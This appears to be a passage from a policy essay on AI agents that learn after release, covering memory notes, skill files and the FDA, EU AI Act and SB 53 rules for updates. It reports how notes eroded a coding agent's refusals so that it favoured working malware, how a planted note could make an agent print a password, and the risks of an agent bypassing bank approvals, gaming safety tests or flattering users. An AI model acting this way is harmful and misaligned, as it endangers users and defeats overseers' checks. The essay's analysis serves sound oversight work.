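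Reading the text is a less reliable way to detect harm than removing it. After Shao and colleagues had software redesign a coding agent's workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The new workflow looked safe because it only produced three solutions and combined them. But when one solution was working malware and another a harmless imitation, the combining step favored the malware because it was more complete. A note such as "run the health check this way" can look just as safe and still lead the agent to print a password.

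A monitor built by Al-Tawaha and colleagues checked the question and the retrieved memories for dangerous combinations before the agent answered. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. Its combined accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its warnings in the medical practice and 60% in the registrar's office were false. Real violations would be rarer in ordinary work, so the share of false warnings would be higher. The monitor could still be practical if a warning only made the agent answer without its memory, but not if a person had to investigate each one.

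Repeated rewriting can also make readable notes wrong. Lam and colleagues describe a memory in which "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and finally "loves very spicy food". If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewrites could reach T × ε. They propose keeping an unalterable log of the original conversations and correcting the notes against it every N rewrites, which would limit the accumulated error to about N × ε plus any error the correction missed. An overseer could use the same log to undo a bad change. But a system that rejects whatever contradicts its records might also reject valid updates, such as a customer's new address.

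*Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent with this kind of record that ran for 23 days. Its developers used the record to reconstruct past decisions. They call the evidence limited, and a few weeks with one system can't show how well the method would work with thousands of agents.

### Faster correction and better self-reports

Learning could make some safety work easier, because a bad rule stored as text, such as the one about refunds, is quick to delete. Instructing agents to treat memories as references and think for themselves, a milder remedy, raised the coding agent's refusal rate only from 54.4% to 66.9%. Since the agent's weights had not changed, deleting all its notes should restore the original 99.4%, but would also lose everything useful in them.

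An agent that learns by updating its weights could practise a situation it had handled badly. This might work better than the current practice of adding another line to its instructions, but it is unclear whether it would succeed, because a method that teaches skills well may not teach values well.

Memory could also help an agent explain itself. Some systems discard a model's reasoning once it has answered, so a bookkeeping agent asked in June about a March payment may have no record of why it made the payment. A detailed memory would include the reason if the agent had recorded it honestly. What an agent chooses to remember might even reveal more about its aims than its answers do. But an agent can't report a problem it doesn't recognise, as with the exposed passwords. Kaplan also notes that a model describes itself using the same weights that may have changed.

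These benefits depend heavily on agents continuing to learn through text. Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, thinks that language models probably can't invent whole new fields of knowledge, and that if they could, they would have to keep changing their weights. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to sell agents whose updates are unlimited and unreadable unless rivals or open-source developers do so first. The essay suggests that companies might instead use such agents internally for hard research and release tested snapshots. Customers could then inspect the memories of the agents they bought, but only the developer could examine the agents that learned most freely.

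## Safety rules for AI systems that change after release

A law could require developers to retest an agent as it learns, or to tell outsiders what has changed. Medical regulators have the most experience with such rules, because makers of diagnostic software often want to retrain it on data from new patients. These regulators have had to decide which changes are large enough to need a new check, and the same problem arises under the newer laws on general AI.

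### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. It evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. A law passed in December 2022 lets makers avoid a new submission by having the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

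The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The maker first describes each change it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with pass marks fixed beforehand. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A plan may cover software that updates itself without human involvement. The maker has to state how often updates will come, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own. The FDA wants each plan to contain only a few changes, specific enough to test, and they can't alter what the device is for. If a maker departs from its plan, selling the device generally becomes illegal and the agency can seize the device.

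In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects instability about as well as the original version. After retraining, the software can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to add this use because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

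This is the closest these rules come to a check on an unexpected jump in ability. But the maker in the example noticed the new ability and wanted to sell it. If a bookkeeping agent learned to bypass a bank's approval system, its provider wouldn't want to advertise that, and tests of its bookkeeping wouldn't reveal it.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, and its maker, IMVARIA, later updated it under a change control plan. The first version used only the scan, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung measurement is missing, the program uses the first version instead.

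*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA staff, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse than the authorised one. Version 1 detected 41.0% of the patients with the disease and correctly ruled it out in 86.6% of the others. Version 2 detected 44.6% and correctly ruled it out in 88.0%, a net gain of three patients in each group. Gains this small could be due to chance, but the update passed easily because the 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so even its lower end was well within the ten-point limit.

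IMVARIA compared version 2 with the version that the FDA had authorised. If it compares every later version with that one too, small losses can't add up unnoticed. A coding company that compared each new model only with the last one could miss such a build-up. The provider of a learning agent could also compare every new version with a fixed earlier one.

The test would be much harder to run every night. It has a 5% chance of passing a version that is exactly ten points worse, so if a maker tested one such version every night, about 18 would pass in a year. Using the same 300 patients each time would also favour versions that happen to suit those patients. Finding new patients would be slow, since doctors had confirmed nearly 95% of the diagnoses with surgical tissue. These problems didn't arise with Fibresolve, because IMVARIA trained version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1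 rather than on cases from the program's use.

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers couldn't identify what was holding makers back. China's regulator is stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it requires makers to lock the algorithm while a device is in use and treats new training data as a major change if performance shifts by a statistically significant amount.

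### When the device contains a language model

In August 2026 the FDA asked for public feedback on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such a device can change through its model, its prompts, its guardrails or the documents it retrieves. The model may belong to another company, which can update it without consulting the device maker. The FDA is considering responses to such changes that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to approval before the change takes effect.

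The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat benchmark tests at intervals, or have clinicians review samples of the device's work. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that current quality rules call for new testing when a maker changes the design, but a generative system may drift without any distinct change. She adds that the FDA has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the monitoring might need new legal powers. The discussion paper does not change any rules (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

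### The EU's high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide whether a person gets credit. Ordinary bookkeeping is not classed as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased output influences what the system learns next. For example, if a lending agent wrongly refused everyone from one district, it would get no repayment data from them, and training on its own decisions would reinforce the mistake.

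High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and pass another after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the provider planned in advance and documented don't count. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be. If "the system will become more accurate through customer feedback" were enough, almost any nightly update would be exempt. If regulators insisted on numerical limits and test methods, the exemption would work much like an FDA plan.

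None of these duties applied in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, it postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The postponed requirements include the rule on feedback loops, and until they apply, a new conformity assessment would have little to check.

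Europe's medical device law shows how strict rules on reassessment can slow learning after release. An update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and the cost often leads makers to sell models that never change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. A proposed reform would introduce change control plans, but these would help only with changes that a maker could foresee when it applied. A sudden improvement in learning across many kinds of work would be hard to describe in such a plan.

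### The largest general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. These duties began in August 2025, and the delay for high-risk systems doesn't affect them. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, whose safety chapter covers the models that pose the greatest risks. For each such model, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe the explanation no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have made the model materially more capable. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before customers get the new version. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

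A developer that retrained its model nightly could therefore release many updates without a full assessment, as long as the original explanation still held. It would make sense to compare the latest model with the one in the report, because no single night's change might seem important. The developer first judges whether the explanation still holds, but the AI Office can challenge that judgment. The July amendment expanded the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

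California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could give officials some warning about a learning agent that a company uses for its own research but has not sold.

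SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, including some models that advanced the frontier. The law doesn't require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however much its abilities have improved.

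Learning from use could eventually push such a model past the threshold, because later training counts toward the total. The earlier estimate was that learning from a million agents' useful experience would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. At that rate, the updates alone would reach 10²⁶ operations in fifty days. A more efficient learner would take longer to reach the threshold, even though it might be more dangerous.

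### Which kinds of learning would trigger a check

The table applies these rules to three ways an agent could learn. The answers for memory and skill files are interpretations because none of the rules deals with such files directly.

| Rule | Nightly weight updates | New text memory | Shared skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | No new approval if each update follows the plan | Probably needs approval or a plan if it could affect safety | The same, if the maker adds it |
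| EU high-risk rules, once they apply | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same test | Same test |
| EU code of practice | Full assessment if the change undermines the case for the model's safety | Same test | Same test, once the developer has reason to think it applies |
| California's SB 53 | New report if the developer considers the model substantially modified | Probably none | Probably none |

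Whether a safety rule applies to a model or to the whole system can determine which changes it covers. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent whose own notes made it much less likely to refuse harmful requests, though its weights stayed the same. A rule about modified models would probably not cover that change. The EU's high-risk rules could, because they apply to the system, but only if the agent did high-risk work and somebody measured the change.

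Requiring a new assessment for every note would be impractical, since an agent may write dozens a day. A regulator could instead approve the memory system once, with limits on what the agent may store and how far its behaviour may move from the tested version. Shared skills are harder to regulate this way because a stranger may write them and a customer may install them. Under the AI Act, a customer who turns a general agent into a high-risk system, for instance by adding a skill for screening job applicants, can take on the provider's duties. A small firm might not realise that installing a skill, which can be just a text file, could give it those duties.

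### Inspections, monitoring and the case for waiting

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that it would be a mistake to fix a safety regime now. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on testing a model after training and before release. If a company updates its model every day, there is no longer a gap between the two, and a law built around such testing would entrench an outdated method. Patel argues that governments that want to evaluate AI companies should inspect them monthly or quarterly instead.

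The EU's timetable partly supports Patel. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first high-risk requirements will apply more than three years later, to systems that may work quite differently from those of 2024. But the code of practice and SB 53 already combine checks at release with periodic reports, so a law doesn't have to rely on checks at release alone.

The most serious problem with his alternative is that AI systems can change much faster than inspectors would visit. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor could, would produce more than 400 between quarterly inspections. OpenAI launched and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in about a week, and a quarterly inspector would probably have arrived after it was over. Inspectors could still find careless testing or a slow decline in safety, but they would need some other trigger to catch a sudden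 change. Governments would also need time to hire inspectors and give them legal access, which is a reason to start before the technology is settled.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants closer supervision because test results lose their value as a model learns. It suggests limits on drift, detailed logs of what a model has learned, and designs that separate the parts responsible for safe behaviour from those that keep learning. It also proposes "continuous certification", in which regulators would watch the model's behaviour in real time. Every evaluation would include an estimate of how long it would remain valid.

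The initiative's own essay raises the best objection: a model that learns from everything it does may also learn from being tested, and get better at passing without becoming safer. A developer could keep test sessions out of the training data, but a regulator would have to verify this. The initiative also concedes that nobody has mature methods for setting limits on drift.

The initiative hopes researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms that make a model refuse harmful requests are still intact after each batch of updates. Such checks could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. Suitable tools don't exist yet, and the drift experiments with Qwen suggest that false alarms could be a problem.

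*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that governments and companies should monitor more than the model. An agent can also become more capable through more computing power, better software around the model or access to restricted data. Good methods for building agents can spread freely once published, and so can skill files. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers follow public benchmarks and code-sharing sites, and reassess models already in use when new techniques appear. In their view, a company that builds a much stronger system on another developer's model should do some of the safety testing itself.

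A critic can object that the underlying model still limits what better software can achieve, so testing the model is the most efficient use of scarce resources. The puzzle experiments support this objection, since the same page of advice helped GLM enormously but hardly helped a smaller model. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can build something dangerous even if the strongest systems get no stronger. They also admit that supervising so many system builders would be difficult, and that rules for whole companies could turn into box-ticking.

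These proposals could be combined, so that the company is inspected regularly and its system is retested between inspections if it drifts past a set limit. But none of the four existing rules requires a developer to release an approved update gradually. A company could finish its assessment, publish its report and, the same night, give a much better learner to every customer that hadn't chosen to stay on an older version.
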